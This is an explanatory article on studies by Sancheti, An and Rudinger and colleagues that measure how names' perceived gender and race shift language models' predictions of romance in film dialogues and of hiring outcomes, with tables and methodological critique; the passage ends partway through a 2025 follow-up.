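# Gender and race in language models' predictions of romantic relationships: the 2024 study by Sancheti, An and Rudinger

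## The group's experiments with names before the study, 2020 to mid-2024

In *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024), Sancheti, An and Rudinger changed the names of characters in film dialogues and had large language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict and write words) identify the two speakers' relationship. The models predicted romance less often when both names suggested the same gender or when at least one name was Asian, but showed no clear bias against interracial pairs as such. Abhilasha Sancheti and Haozhe An, both of the University of Maryland, College Park, contributed equally. Rachel Rudinger was An's doctoral adviser there.

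For four years before the study, Rudinger, and later An, ran experiments that gave language models the same text with different names in it. Newer systems have long since surpassed the models they tested, which ranged from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama 2, so the figures below are mainly of historical interest. The method and the open questions carried over into the 2024 study.

### Name substitution and counterfactual fairness

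First names can be strongly linked to gender and race across a population, even though a name is weak evidence about any one person. In the United States, researchers can measure this link using the Social Security Administration's counts of baby names by sex and a dataset that Evan Rosenman and colleagues compiled from voter files, which gives the racial make-up of the people with each name. Employers respond to these associations. In a 2004 résumé experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applicants with African American-sounding names got fewer opportunities than similarly qualified applicants with White-sounding names. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so it was reasonable to suspect that their output would also vary with the gender and race associated with a name.

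Name substitution tests for this by changing only the names in a text and checking whether the model's answer changes. *Uncovering, Understanding, and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models* (An, 2025), the dissertation that gathers most of this work, gives a simple example. A researcher tells a model that "Nichelle is cautious about who she speaks to" and asks it to describe Nichelle's personality, then asks again with "Nancy" in place of "Nichelle". The description should not change, because the situation is the same. With a list of names and a stock of such sentences, a researcher can generate millions of test cases automatically.

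Behind the test stands a standard called counterfactual fairness. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, called a decision fair towards a person if it would be the same in a world where that person belonged to a different demographic group. An adopts their formal version. A predictor Ŷ meets the standard if, for every outcome y and every other value a′ that the protected attribute A (gender, say) could take,

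$$P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a) = P(\hat{Y}_{A \leftarrow a'}(U) = y \mid X = x, A = a)$$

Here X stands for the other observable features, and U for background factors that neither A nor X causes. The left side is the probability of outcome y for the person as they are. The right side is the probability of y for the same person if A had been a′.

A name swap only roughly approximates that comparison. In the causal version, a change in A also changes whatever depends on A, whereas a swap changes only the name. If a film character had been a man instead of a woman, the screenwriter might have given him different lines, but a swap keeps the original ones. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues more generally that applying the standard requires choosing which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to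 the actual one. The name experiments use a counterfactual world in which only the name is different.

That choice suits some tasks better than others. "What year was Adam Smith born?" and "What year was Bessie Smith born?" have different answers (1723 and 1894), so a model that ignored the name could not answer both correctly. Names are also only a rough indicator of demographic traits. An notes that the category "Asian" groups Japanese and Indian names together, that a name's associations change with time and place, and that the available records sort gender into two classes. Some traits, such as sexual orientation, cannot be inferred from a first name.

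### Famous namesakes, stereotypes and word pieces

In the earliest of the experiments, *You are grounded!* (2020), Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord tested whether language models treat a common given name as a reference to its most famous bearer. The work had little to do with gender or race. They gave several models prompts ending in a name and looked at the predicted next word. After a phrase about a new CNN report and the name "Donald", the largest version of GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, gave "Trump" a probability of 99%, which might be sensible in a news story. But "Trump" was still the most likely next word, at 34%, when the prompt introduced Donald as the writer's best friend. The source of the training text seemed to matter, since GPT-2, which had learned from web pages, completed the names of people in the news far more often than its predecessor GPT, which had learned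 from fiction.

Shwartz and colleagues then had the models write 50 continuations of "Donald is a" and of the same phrase with other names. The continuations for Donald, Hillary and Bernie were unusually easy to tell apart from those for other names, and often more negative in tone. To test whether names also affected a practical task, the researchers wrote 26 question templates with two characters each and swapped the characters' names. Models trained on a standard reading-comprehension dataset changed their answer in roughly 7% to 16% of cases. For models trained on Winogrande, a set of puzzles full of interchangeable names, the rate was 2.5% or lower, which suggests that the right training can remove much of the effect.

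They paired only names of the same gender, to keep gender out of the comparison, and used mostly common names, which skew White and Western. So the paper left open how a name's perceived race or gender affects models, and how models handle very uncommon names. The authors expected any harm involving uncommon names to fall disproportionately on minorities.

An's first project with Rudinger was about race and gender. Most bias tests of the time checked a model for each stereotype on a list of suspected ones, so they could not find a stereotype that nobody had thought to list. In *SODAPOP*, which appeared at a conference in 2023, An, Li and colleagues (2022) chose the names in advance but used a machine to generate the stereotypes. They started from Social IQa, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. For a given situation and the question "How would you describe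 [NAME]?", a language model repeatedly replaced up to three words in the correct answer to produce thousands of wrong answers. A second model, a version of Google's BERT trained on Social IQa, then had to pick the correct answer from among the wrong ones.

A word's success rate for a name is the share of wrong answers containing that word that the model chooses over the correct one when that name is in the text. The team built 19.2 million questions from 220 names and 50 situations, and found that "violent" and "dead" had higher success rates when the name was typical of Black women, while "outgoing" and "funny" had higher rates when it was typical of White women. The gaps were small, around 4% of the average success rate for each of these words. Not all the words tied to Black women's names were hostile, and the one most tied to them was "innocent". The contrast was sharper within one situation,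 where "vicious" and "brutal" topped the list for Black women's names and "educated" and "caring" topped the list for White women's.

Four methods meant to remove bias from the model did not eliminate the pattern. After one that targeted race, "violent" was as strongly associated with Black women's names as before. An and colleagues also tested how well a simple clustering procedure could separate groups of names using only their success rates, where guessing would score 0.5. The procedure scored 0.98 when separating White women's names from White men's, but only 0.52 when separating Asian women's names from Asian men's.

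SODAPOP could show that a model treated names differently, but not whether race or gender was the cause. Language models split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary before processing it, keeping common words whole and breaking up rarer ones. The number of pieces in a word is its tokenization length, which for names varies with demographics. White men's names appear most often in the training text, so they are also the most likely to remain a single piece. The models may therefore have been reacting to how rare the names were and how they were split, with the racial pattern as a by-product. If so, engineers might have been able to find a technical fix, but the effect on people with those names would have been the same until they did.

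An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tried to separate the two explanations. They grouped 686 names by race, gender and tokenization length, and ran the SODAPOP procedure on each name. This gave every name a list of success rates, one per word. For "Nichelle" and "violent", the model chose 183 of 5,457 wrong answers, a little over 3%. They then took two groups that differed in only one respect and tested whether a name's list was enough to identify its group.

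The groups of names were nearly always separable. Single-token names of Black women and single-token names of White women separated perfectly, so race mattered even with tokenization length held constant. Names from the same demographic group but of different tokenization lengths also separated, so length mattered with demographics held constant. RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave similar but weaker results. This is good evidence that demographics and tokenization length each have their own effect, though near-perfect separation shows only that the difference in treatment is consistent, and it may be small. Name frequency is harder to rule out as an explanation. The names clustered only weakly by frequency, but frequency correlates with tokenization length, and the comparisons did not hold frequency constant.

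The one conspicuous exception was that single-piece names of Asian men and Asian women were indistinguishable, much as in SODAPOP. This was a detail in a large chart at the time, but the 2024 study gave the same weak gender signal as a possible reason for its results on Asian names.

An and Rudinger also tried to reduce these associations by training the model again on a Social IQa training set sixteen times as large, with names spread evenly over demographic groups and tokenization lengths. This barely helped, and they concluded that the associations come mainly from the first, general phase of training and that later training on balanced names is not enough to undo them.

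### Hiring emails

By 2024 the field had moved from models that pick an answer to models that follow instructions and write freely. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) tested names on these newer models in hiring, the setting that Bertrand and Mullainathan had studied. They asked models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of an application. The prompt gave the applicant's first name but not the outcome, so the model had to choose between acceptance and rejection. Five phrasings, 41 job settings (one of which named no job) and four levels of stated qualification made 820 templates. The researchers filled these with 300 names, 50 for each combination of two genders and three racial or ethnic groups (White, Black and Hispanic). They left out Asian names because fewer than 15 met the criteria for inclusion.

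Three models, Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B, wrote 756,000 emails each; two others wrote smaller sets. A simple classifier, which never saw the names, sorted the emails into acceptances and rejections. These are the acceptance rates over all job settings, in percent:

| Names | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White female | 54.88 | 49.65 | 34.02 |
| White male | 57.16 | 49.51 | 33.14 |
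| Black female | 57.16 | 50.70 | 33.05 |
| Black male | 55.90 | 49.45 | 32.46 |
| Hispanic female | 56.99 | 49.02 | 32.26 |
| Hispanic male | 54.90 | 47.36 | 30.38 |

An and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether such gaps could be due to chance. They measured the difference between one group's acceptance rate and the overall rate, then shuffled the group labels at random 5,000 times and measured it again after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a bigger difference than the real one, and it estimates the probability of seeing such a gap if acceptance were unrelated to group. They ran the test separately for each job and then combined the results. Llama2-13B's acceptance rate was significantly above the overall rate for White women's names (34.02%) and significantly below it for Hispanic men's names (30.38%), both at the 1% level.

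A gap of 3.64 percentage points is small, but the authors argue that it should still worry people because a hiring process has many stages and slight disadvantages can add up. That is a fair point, though employers would be unlikely to let a model decide based only on a first name and one sentence, and the authors present the experiment as an early warning.

It is clearer that names had an effect than which groups they favored. Hispanic men's names did badly in all three columns of the table, but White women's names came first with Llama2-13B and last with Mistral-7B. When the prompt described the applicant as "somewhat qualified", Mistral-7B accepted 52.83% of White men's names and 42.90% of White women's, but this gap largely vanished when the applicant was "highly qualified". An and colleagues warned that the models' sensitivity to race and gender may be "idiosyncratic and prompt-sensitive".

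In both SODAPOP and the hiring study, the model judged one person at a time, predicting what Nichelle is like or whether an applicant gets the job. Sancheti and colleagues asked about two people at once, so they could test for biases about couples that a single name can't reveal. For example, two women's names in a dialogue between lovers indicate a same-gender couple, and a model that assumes couples consist of a man and a woman may fail to recognize the romance. Two names can also suggest different races, which made it possible to study interracial couples.

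## The 2024 study: the same dialogue with different gender pairings

Sancheti and colleagues presented their paper in November 2024 at a natural language processing conference in Miami. It starts with a film conversation between a husband and wife. Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, predicted a romantic relationship when one character had a man's name and the other a woman's. When both names suggested the same gender, it predicted a non-romantic relationship, although the lines were the same. A single example is weak evidence, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 271 dialogues and about 3,100 pairs of names.

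### From film script to answer

The dialogues came from an existing dataset, *DDRel* (Jia, Huang and Zhu, 2020), which contains 6,300 conversations from the scripts of 300 films. In each conversation, two characters alternate for at least three turns without a third person interrupting. An annotator read plot synopses and assigned pairs of characters one of 13 relationship types, such as "siblings", "colleague/partners" or "opponents", but left out more than half of the pairs because no single type clearly fitted. Every dialogue between two characters has the label given to the pair, so all dialogues between lovers are labelled "lovers", even those with no romantic content.

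Sancheti and colleagues used the DDRel test set, which has 610 dialogues between 78 pairs of characters. They kept the 327 dialogues in which a man talks to a woman, because no same-gender pair in the test set has a romantic label. For the gender experiment, they also removed dialogues with words that reveal a speaker's gender, such as "sir", "ma'am" or "father", which left 271.

The researchers then chose 30 names each for Asian, Black and White people and 23 for Hispanic people, for whom they found fewer suitable names. More than 80% of the people with each name belonged to that group. They grouped the names into ten bins by the percentage of babies with each name who were girls. The bins are narrow at the ends (0–2%, for example) and wide in the middle (25–50%). The White list runs from Zoltan (0% female) through Campbell (53.9%) to Margarete (100%). Within each racial group, they tried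 every pair of different names in both orders, or 870 combinations for a list of 30.

The team put each altered dialogue into the same prompt, which told the model to read a conversation between two named people, choose their relationship from the 13 types and explain the choice. The team counted "lovers", "spouse" and "courtship" as romantic, and the other ten types and any answer outside the list as not romantic. Besides Llama2-7B, the team also tested Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, using the chat versions of both Llama models. The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters. All the models were set to choose the most probable next word every time, so that differences between answers would come from the speakers' names and not from random sampling.

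Their main score was romantic recall, the share of the dialogues labelled romantic that the model also calls romantic. They also reported precision, the share of the model's "romantic" answers that match the label:

$$\text{romantic recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

TP is the number of romantic dialogues that the model labels romantic, FN is the number it misses, and FP is the number of non-romantic dialogues it labels romantic. The researchers focused on recall because they expected heteronormative bias, a tendency to assume that couples consist of a man and a woman, to make the model miss romances between people of the same gender.

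### Lower recall for same-gender pairs

Llama2-7B had lower recall for same-gender pairs than for different-gender pairs, and lower recall for two men's names than for two women's names in all four racial groups. Recall was also higher when a gender-neutral name was paired with a woman's name than with a man's. The gap in recall between two women's names and different-gender pairs was smaller for Asian and Hispanic names, possibly because the model gets less gender information from them. The other two models showed similar trends. Precision for Llama2-7B stayed between 0.78 and 0.84 across all name pairs.

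Sancheti and colleagues tested whether the model was reacting to a mismatch between names and lines, which could arise if screenwriters give men and women different kinds of lines. They swapped both genders, so that the woman's lines carried a man's name and the man's lines a woman's. Recall was about the same as with the original genders. Since two mismatched speakers made little difference, one mismatched speaker in a same-gender pair should not matter much either.

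Using the same dialogue with different gender pairings controls well for how individual characters talk, but it can't rule out clues about the couple as a whole. For example, an argument over an unplanned pregnancy fits a man and a woman, in either order, much better than it fits two men. The researchers acknowledge a related problem with pronouns. Their filter did not remove lines such as "You do love him, don't you?", which hint at the listener's sexual orientation.

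The data also contain no same-gender couples, because screenwriters wrote every romantic dialogue for a man and a woman. The experiment therefore could not measure how well the models handle the way same-gender partners talk, in films or in life. Sancheti and colleagues list this among their limitations and restrict their conclusion to cases in which same-gender partners behave much as different-gender couples do, which still includes a lot of ordinary conversation.

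They also used only one prompt. Before substituting any names, they tried several wordings on the original dialogues and kept the most accurate one, so they can't have picked it for producing a bias. But another wording might have produced a larger or smaller gap. In the group's hiring study, changing how the prompt described the applicant changed which names a model favored.

The paper calls several differences "significant" but reports no significance test for them, although the hiring study used a permutation test. The gender pattern is unlikely to be pure chance, because every pair of names went through the same dialogues and the pattern recurs across racial groups and models. Its size is less certain, because the 271 dialogues come from at most 78 pairs of characters, and a few film couples who contribute many dialogues could have a large influence on the averages.

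### The scores without names

Sancheti and colleagues also ran an anonymised baseline, in which the characters were named X and Y, to see what the models predicted from the dialogue alone. They published the scores as ratios, and the table below gives whole-number counts reconstructed from those ratios. These counts imply that 212 of the 271 dialogues were labelled romantic and 59 were not. The last row shows the score of a program that ignores the dialogue and always answers "romantic".

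| Model | "Romantic" answers | Correct | Wrong | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 183 | 146 | 37 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Llama2-13B | 74 | 64 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-7B | 52 | 43 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Always "romantic" | 271 | 212 | 59 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Llama2-7B called 69% of the romantic dialogues romantic, but it also called 63% of the non-romantic ones romantic (37 of 59). With so few non-romantic dialogues, that difference could easily be chance, so the model could hardly tell the two kinds apart. Its precision of 0.80 is high mainly because most of the dialogues were romantic. All three models were less accurate than the program that always gives the same answer.

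This affects how to read the main result. Sancheti and colleagues take the steady precision to mean that the model's romantic predictions are precise for every pairing, and that it simply makes fewer of them for same-gender pairs. But the lower end of their range, 0.78, is what a model would get by guessing. The relation between the quantities is

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1 - \text{precision}} = \frac{212}{59} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

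where the false-alarm rate is the share of non-romantic dialogues that the model calls romantic. Putting in 0.78 and 0.84 shows that, whatever the names, Llama2-7B was only about 1 to 1.5 times as likely to answer "romantic" for a romantic dialogue as for a non-romantic one. If recall drops a long way while that ratio barely moves, false alarms must be dropping as well.

The most likely explanation is therefore that two same-gender names made the model answer "romantic" less often for all kinds of dialogue, including those between colleagues or siblings. This differs from understanding a love scene between a man and a woman but not the same scene between two men. It is still a bias, because changing only the names changed the answer. But the experiment is better evidence of the models' assumptions than of their ability to infer relationships from conversation.

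### One name hidden

Recall was lowest when both characters had men's names, and Sancheti and colleagues wondered whether a woman's name might encourage romantic answers whoever the other character is. To test this, they named one character and called the other X. The table shows romantic recall with a man's name, then with a woman's, when the name was given to a character of the same gender.

| Model | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
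|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.6049 / 0.6663 | 0.6069 / 0.6572 | 0.6292 / 0.7093 | 0.6387 / 0.6887 |
| Llama2-13B | 0.2991 / 0.3090 | 0.3066 / 0.3054 | 0.3021 / 0.3206 | 0.3149 / 0.3121 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1789 / 0.1895 | 0.1855 / 0.1922 | 0.1986 / 0.2048 | 0.1895 / 0.1942 |

The results for Llama2-7B support the idea. Recall was 5 to 8 percentage points higher with women's names than with men's, and 2 to 6 points higher when the name went to a character of the other gender. The support is much weaker for the other models. One romantic dialogue changes recall by about half a percentage point, so most of Mistral's differences in the table amount to one or two dialogues. With Llama2-13B, recall was very slightly higher for men's names among Black and White names, but it was higher for women's names in every group when the genders were swapped.

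With both names hidden, Llama2-7B's recall was 0.6887. In the first row, only a Hispanic woman's name raised it. A White woman's name left it unchanged, and the other names in that row lowered it, though by less than men's names did.

The researchers offer two explanations. Fiction often casts women mainly as love interests, so a model trained on it may associate women's names with romance in general. Or the model may in effect average over the possible genders of X, in which case a man's name would score lower if the bias against male couples were stronger than the bias against female couples. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because both predict the same scores.

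### Whether a model should use base rates

A more basic objection to treating the gap as a fault is that same-gender couples are rare compared with different-gender ones, and a good predictor may take that into account. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *More Female Than Male Same-Sex Couple Households in the United States* (2026), same-sex couples made up about 1.4 million American households in 2024, or 1.0% of the total. NCFMR's *Married Same-Sex and Different-Sex Couples*, a profile from a family research center at Bowling Green State University, puts the same-sex share of married couples at 1.4%. The relevant rate for a predictor is how often two people who are talking to each other are a couple. Neither figure measures this, but it is surely lower for two men or two women than for a man and a woman.

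Bayes' rule shows how much the gender pairing should matter. After reading a dialogue, the odds that the two speakers are a couple equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how many times likelier the dialogue is between a couple than between other people. For illustration, if half of the man-and-woman pairs in films were couples and 2% of the same-gender pairs were, a flirtatious exchange ten times likelier between couples would make the chance of romance 91% for a man and a woman but 17% for two women. A marriage proposal a thousand times likelier between couples would put both pairs above 95%. By this reasoning, names should matter a lot when a dialogue is ambiguous and very little when it is clear.

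A single DDRel dialogue often doesn't contain enough information to identify the speakers' relationship. When Jia and colleagues showed volunteers one dialogue at a time, the volunteers picked the right one of the 13 relationship types only 38.5% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 63.45% when they could read all the dialogues between the same two characters.

Sancheti and colleagues argue that substituting names should not change a fair and robust model's predictions much, because what people say to each other is better evidence than their names. This applies the standard of counterfactual fairness to couples. A predictor that relies on base rates may be right more often overall, but its mistakes fall mostly on same-gender couples, whom it will miss more often because most same-gender pairs are not couples.

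Researchers disagree about how strictly models should treat groups equally. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) criticizes the field for focusing too much on identical treatment, but also warns that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that a rigid rule of identical treatment can cause models to make serious factual errors. Both papers discuss fairness in general and don't settle whether models should treat groups differently when predicting relationships.

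The base-rate argument is sound, but it could only excuse a model that relied on names when the dialogue was ambiguous. Sancheti and colleagues did not sort their dialogues by clarity, so their results don't show whether the gap closes for clear cases such as marriage proposals. Comparing clear and ambiguous dialogues would be a simple way to settle this. Llama2-7B does not appear to use the evidence in the dialogue carefully, since its answers in the anonymised baseline depended little on whether the dialogue was romantic.

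### The harms the authors foresee

Sancheti and colleagues worry that models could misrepresent a group or keep its members from receiving something that others get. For instance, a program that writes stories based on people's social media posts might leave out or misdescribe events in the lives of gay and bisexual people, making them less visible. The researchers also imagine an advertising system that offers low-interest home loans to couples it identifies as married from their interactions on social media. If the model fails to recognize that same-gender couples are married, they never see the offer.

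These scenarios are hypothetical. An advertiser would have little use for a model that does worse than always giving the same answer, and in many places could find out who is married more easily. The loan example still shows why the base-rate defense may not satisfy the people affected. A married couple who miss the offer aren't helped by the system's guesses being right on average.

Being identified can also do harm. The researchers note that people often choose carefully whom to tell about a romance, and that predicting relationships may require private data. They recommend that anyone who deploys such a system tell the people it affects, and keep its predictions confidential unless they agree to disclosure. A model with higher recall could be more dangerous for same-gender couples who have not told their families or employers, because it would identify more of them.

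## The 2024 study: race pairings and the lower scores for Asian names

The study's other main experiment was about race. Interracial marriage was not legal throughout the United States until 1967, and psychologists have documented prejudice against interracial couples since then. Sancheti and colleagues hypothesized that language models had learned some of this prejudice from their training text. If so, the models would fail to identify a romantic relationship more often when the two names suggested different races.

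The researchers chose 80 new first names, ten for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups. At least 90% of the babies with each name had to be of one gender. For Asian, Black and Hispanic names, at least 90% of the people with the name also had to belong to the corresponding group. For White names, the researchers lowered this threshold to 70% because people from other groups often adopt English names. The White lists contain some of the most common names in the country, such as Mary and James. The Black lists include Latoya and Deandre, the Hispanic lists Yesenia and Heriberto, and the Asian lists Thuy and Hoang.

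In this experiment, the woman in each dialogue got a woman's name and the man got a man's name, so the names never clashed with words like "ma'am" or "father". The researchers could therefore use all 327 dialogues between a man and a woman, including the 56 they had removed from the gender experiment. Forty women's names and forty men's names make 1,600 pairs, or 100 for each combination of the woman's group and the man's. The models, prompt and scoring method were the same as in the gender experiment.

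### No clear penalty for interracial pairs

Among Black, Hispanic and White names, recall varied somewhat between combinations, but it was about as high for mixed pairs as for pairs from a single group. Recall was lower for pairs that included an Asian name, and lowest when both names were Asian. Prejudice against interracial couples should instead have produced lower recall for mixed pairs than for pairs from a single group. In the 2025 dissertation, An accordingly describes the finding as "underprediction of romantic relationships for couples involving Asian names".

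Llama2-7B's internal representations of names contained information about race. The researchers trained simple classifiers to pick out one group's names from these representations, and the classifiers were right 94.2% of the time for White names and 89.5% for Hispanic names, compared with about 51% for guessing. The classifiers may have relied partly on how common the names were, since the White names are much more common than the rest. Still, the model represented the groups differently, and it seems to have made little use of this when it labelled relationships.

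The researchers rightly say only that they found no strong evidence of prejudice. They gave no confidence intervals, so it is hard to know how large a penalty the experiment could have missed. The experiment also tested only how models label film dialogues. A model could do this without prejudice and still describe interracial couples in a prejudiced way when writing a story.

### Lower recall for Asian names

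Llama2-7B's recall was lower whenever at least one name was Asian, and it fell to 0.68 when both were. Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B showed a similar trend.

Llama2-7B's precision stayed between 0.80 and 0.82 for every combination. As in the gender experiment, this is only a little better than always answering "romantic", which would score 0.77 here. Precision this close to that baseline can't show whether Asian names made the model miss romances in particular or just answer "romantic" less often.

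### Reading gender from the names

Sancheti and colleagues suspected that pairs of Asian names scored lower because the model couldn't tell the names' genders. Every pair in the race experiment consists of a man's name and a woman's name, so the model's heteronormative bias should raise the score of any pair whose genders it recognizes. Asian pairs would then score lower even if the model had no separate bias against Asian couples.

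To test it, the researchers looked at how the model represents names. A language model turns each word in a text into a long list of numbers, called a contextualized embedding because the numbers depend on the surrounding text. The researchers put the 80 names into 30 randomly chosen dialogues, half of them romantic, and collected 209,800 embeddings from Llama2-7B, or about 2,600 per name. They then tried to predict gender from the embeddings with logistic regression, a simple statistical method that computes

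$$P(\text{woman's name} \mid e) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot e + b))}$$

Here *e* is the embedding, *w* contains one weight for each number in *e*, and *b* is a constant. The method sets *w* and *b* to the values that best fit the training examples.

The researchers trained a separate classifier for each racial group on 70% of the group's names and tested it on the other 30%, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing names. They did this five times with different random splits. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, its standard deviation across the five splits in percentage points, and the accuracy of always guessing the more frequent gender.

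| Names | Accuracy | Standard deviation | Always the same guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3 | 12.7 | 54.2 |
| Hispanic | 80.5 | 13.0 | 54.2 |
| Black | 96.4 | 2.9 | 54.2 |
| White | 99.9 | 0.2 | 53.9 |

For Asian names, the classifier did no better than guessing. This fits both the explanation and the group's earlier experiments, in which other models treated Asian men's and women's names almost identically.

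However, the test used only 20 names per group, so the researchers trained each classifier on 14 names and tested it on six. Each misread name changes the accuracy by about 17 points, which helps explain the large spread for Asian names. Fourteen names are also very few for finding a pattern among the 4,096 numbers in each embedding. Since the same method worked almost perfectly for White names, the gender signal in the Asian names is very likely weaker, but the test can't show that it is absent. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, later trained similar classifiers for newer models on 470 names, 90 of them Asian, but reported accuracy only for all groups combined.

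The gender experiment gives some reason to think that Llama2-7B gets some gender information from Asian names. Its recall was higher for Asian women's names than for Asian men's, as in the other groups, both when the researchers showed two names and when they hid one. If the model got no gender information from Asian names, its recall should not have differed consistently. The comparison between the experiments is loose because the gender experiment used a different list, with more Chinese and Korean names and only a dozen Asian names for each gender.

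The scores with one name hidden also offer some support for the researchers' explanation, though the evidence is mixed. If the explanation is right, non-Asian names should lose most of their advantage in this test, because the model can't infer that the pair is a man and a woman. Averaged across men's and women's names, recall was 0.636 for Asian names and 0.632 for Black names. A model with a strong direct bias against Asian names would probably have scored them lower. But White and Hispanic names still scored about 3 points higher than Asian names, at 0.664 and 0.669.

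### Comparing Asian names with no names

If Asian names lower recall only because they conceal gender, then hiding the names completely should lower it by about as much. This can be checked against the researchers' anonymised baseline, in which the characters are called X and Y. The counts below are again reconstructed from the published ratios.

| Model | "Romantic" answers | Correct | Wrong | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
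|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 222 | 179 | 43 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Llama2-13B | 92 | 80 | 12 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 69 | 58 | 11 | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Always "romantic" | 327 | 251 | 76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The paper reports a recall of 0.3287 for Llama2-13B, but this is probably a typo, because the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) in the same row implies a recall of 0.3187.

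With X and Y in place of names, Llama2-7B's recall was 0.7131, compared with 0.68 for two Asian names. So the explanation can account for Asian pairs doing worse than other pairs, but not for their doing worse than X and Y. The latter gap is small, about 8 of the 251 romantic dialogues. A pair of characters in the test set has about eight dialogues on average, so a single film couple could account for the gap.

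The gap may exist because X and Y are not a neutral comparison. In the gender experiment, most names, including those of White men, lowered recall compared with hiding both names. The model may also have mistaken some Asian pairs for two men or two women, which would lower recall more than not knowing their genders. Or it may have a slight bias against Asian names unrelated to gender.

Researchers could check for such a bias by stating each speaker's gender in the prompt. If Asian pairs then scored as high as the others, missing gender information would be the likely cause of the original gap. The existing data allow a rougher check. In many of the 56 dialogues with words like "ma'am" or "father", the model can infer a speaker's gender without the name, so Asian names should lower scores less there than in the other 271. The paper does not make this comparison. The researchers examined only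 Llama2-7B's embeddings, so the explanation is untested for the other two models.

Sancheti, An and Rudinger also did not control for how common the names are or for tokenization length, although An and Rudinger had shown a year earlier that length affects a model's answers separately from demographics. Rarity alone is unlikely to explain the lower scores for Asian names, since Lakeisha and Heriberto are far less common than Mary and James, yet Black and Hispanic pairs scored about as high as White ones. An effect from the spelling of the Asian names is harder to rule out. Two of them, Hang and Sang, are also English verbs, and the model may not always have treated them as names.

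### A mostly Vietnamese list

"Asian" is a much broader word than the evidence supports. Of the 20 Asian names, 19 are Vietnamese, though a few, such as Hai and Xuan, are also Chinese, and the other, Eun, is Korean. None is typically Indian, Japanese or Filipino, so it is unclear whether a couple called Priya and Rahul would also get a lower score.

The name data partly explain the lower scores for Asian names. In the hiring study, An and colleagues had required names to occur more than 1,000 times in the voter files, and too few Asian names qualified. Sancheti and colleagues included names with as few as 200 occurrences. The files come from six Southern states, which have relatively few Asian voters, and Vietnamese Americans make up a larger share of Asian Americans there than nationally. The 90% threshold also excluded the English names that many Asian Americans use, so the results don't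 cover Asian American couples with names such as David and Jennifer.

It is often hard to tell a person's gender from a Vietnamese given name without the middle name. Nguyen-Viet (2025), in *The Linguistic Landscape of Gender in Vietnamese Personal Names*, explains that the middle name Thị always indicates a woman and Văn always a man. In a sample of university entrance candidates from 2006, about 66% of the women had Thị and 18% of the men had Văn. Both men and women have the given names Hải and Ngọc, while Hạnh is feminine in Thúy Hạnh and masculine in Đức Hạnh. Cultural Atlas' *Vietnamese Culture*, an online guide, lists Xuân as another name that both genders share. The study's list includes all four, with Hai as a man's name and Ngoc, Hanh and Xuan as women's names.

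The list also leaves out accents, which distinguish words in Vietnamese. For example, Dũng, a man's name meaning "courage", becomes Dung, a name both men and women use.

Each name on the list is strongly linked to one gender in American birth records. But a language model also learns from text about people in Vietnam, where some of the same spellings are names for both men and women. For names like Ngoc and Hanh, a weak gender signal may therefore accurately reflect how people use them. If so, better training would not necessarily strengthen the signal, and the remedy would be to make the model's answers depend less on gender.

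Researchers should now find it easier to compile a more varied list of Asian names. According to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026), files that the Census Bureau released in April 2026 give the national racial make-up of people with each of 53,616 first names. The files omit names with fewer than 100 occurrences, which disproportionately excludes names from immigrant communities, so some of the names researchers need would still be hard to find.

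## Names and couples in newer models, 2025 and 2026

The three models in the 2024 study date from 2023. In July 2025, An and colleagues published the group's next paper, on gender and occupation. They examined how models represent the gender of a name, which the 2024 study had used to explain the lower scores for Asian names. They tested four newer open models (Llama-3.1-8B, a later version of Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B and Phi-3.5-mini) with 470 names chosen in much the same way as in 2024, but did not rerun the dialogue experiment.

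### A gender score for names

In 2024 the researchers trained a classifier on names' full embeddings. The 2025 method instead gives each name a single number for gender. It relies on an idea from older research on word embeddings, that "she" differs from "he" in much the same way as other female words differ from their male counterparts. If so, these differences point in roughly the same direction, and a name's position along that direction shows how feminine its representation is.

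To find the direction, the researchers used nine pairs of words. They took 3,000 Wikipedia sentences containing each word and copied each sentence with the other word of the pair in its place, so that both words appeared in the same 6,000 contexts. They averaged each word's embeddings over these contexts and subtracted the midpoint of its pair, which leaves only what separates the two words. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the direction in which a set of points varies most, then gave the gender direction *g*:

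$$g = \mathrm{PC}_1\{\, w - c_j \,:\, w \in \text{pair } j,\ j = 1, \dots, 9 \,\}, \qquad c_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_j^{\text{female}} + w_j^{\text{male}}\right)$$

The gender score of a name with embedding *n* is the dot product *n · g*, which multiplies each number in *n* by the corresponding number in *g* and adds up the results. A higher score means a more feminine representation.

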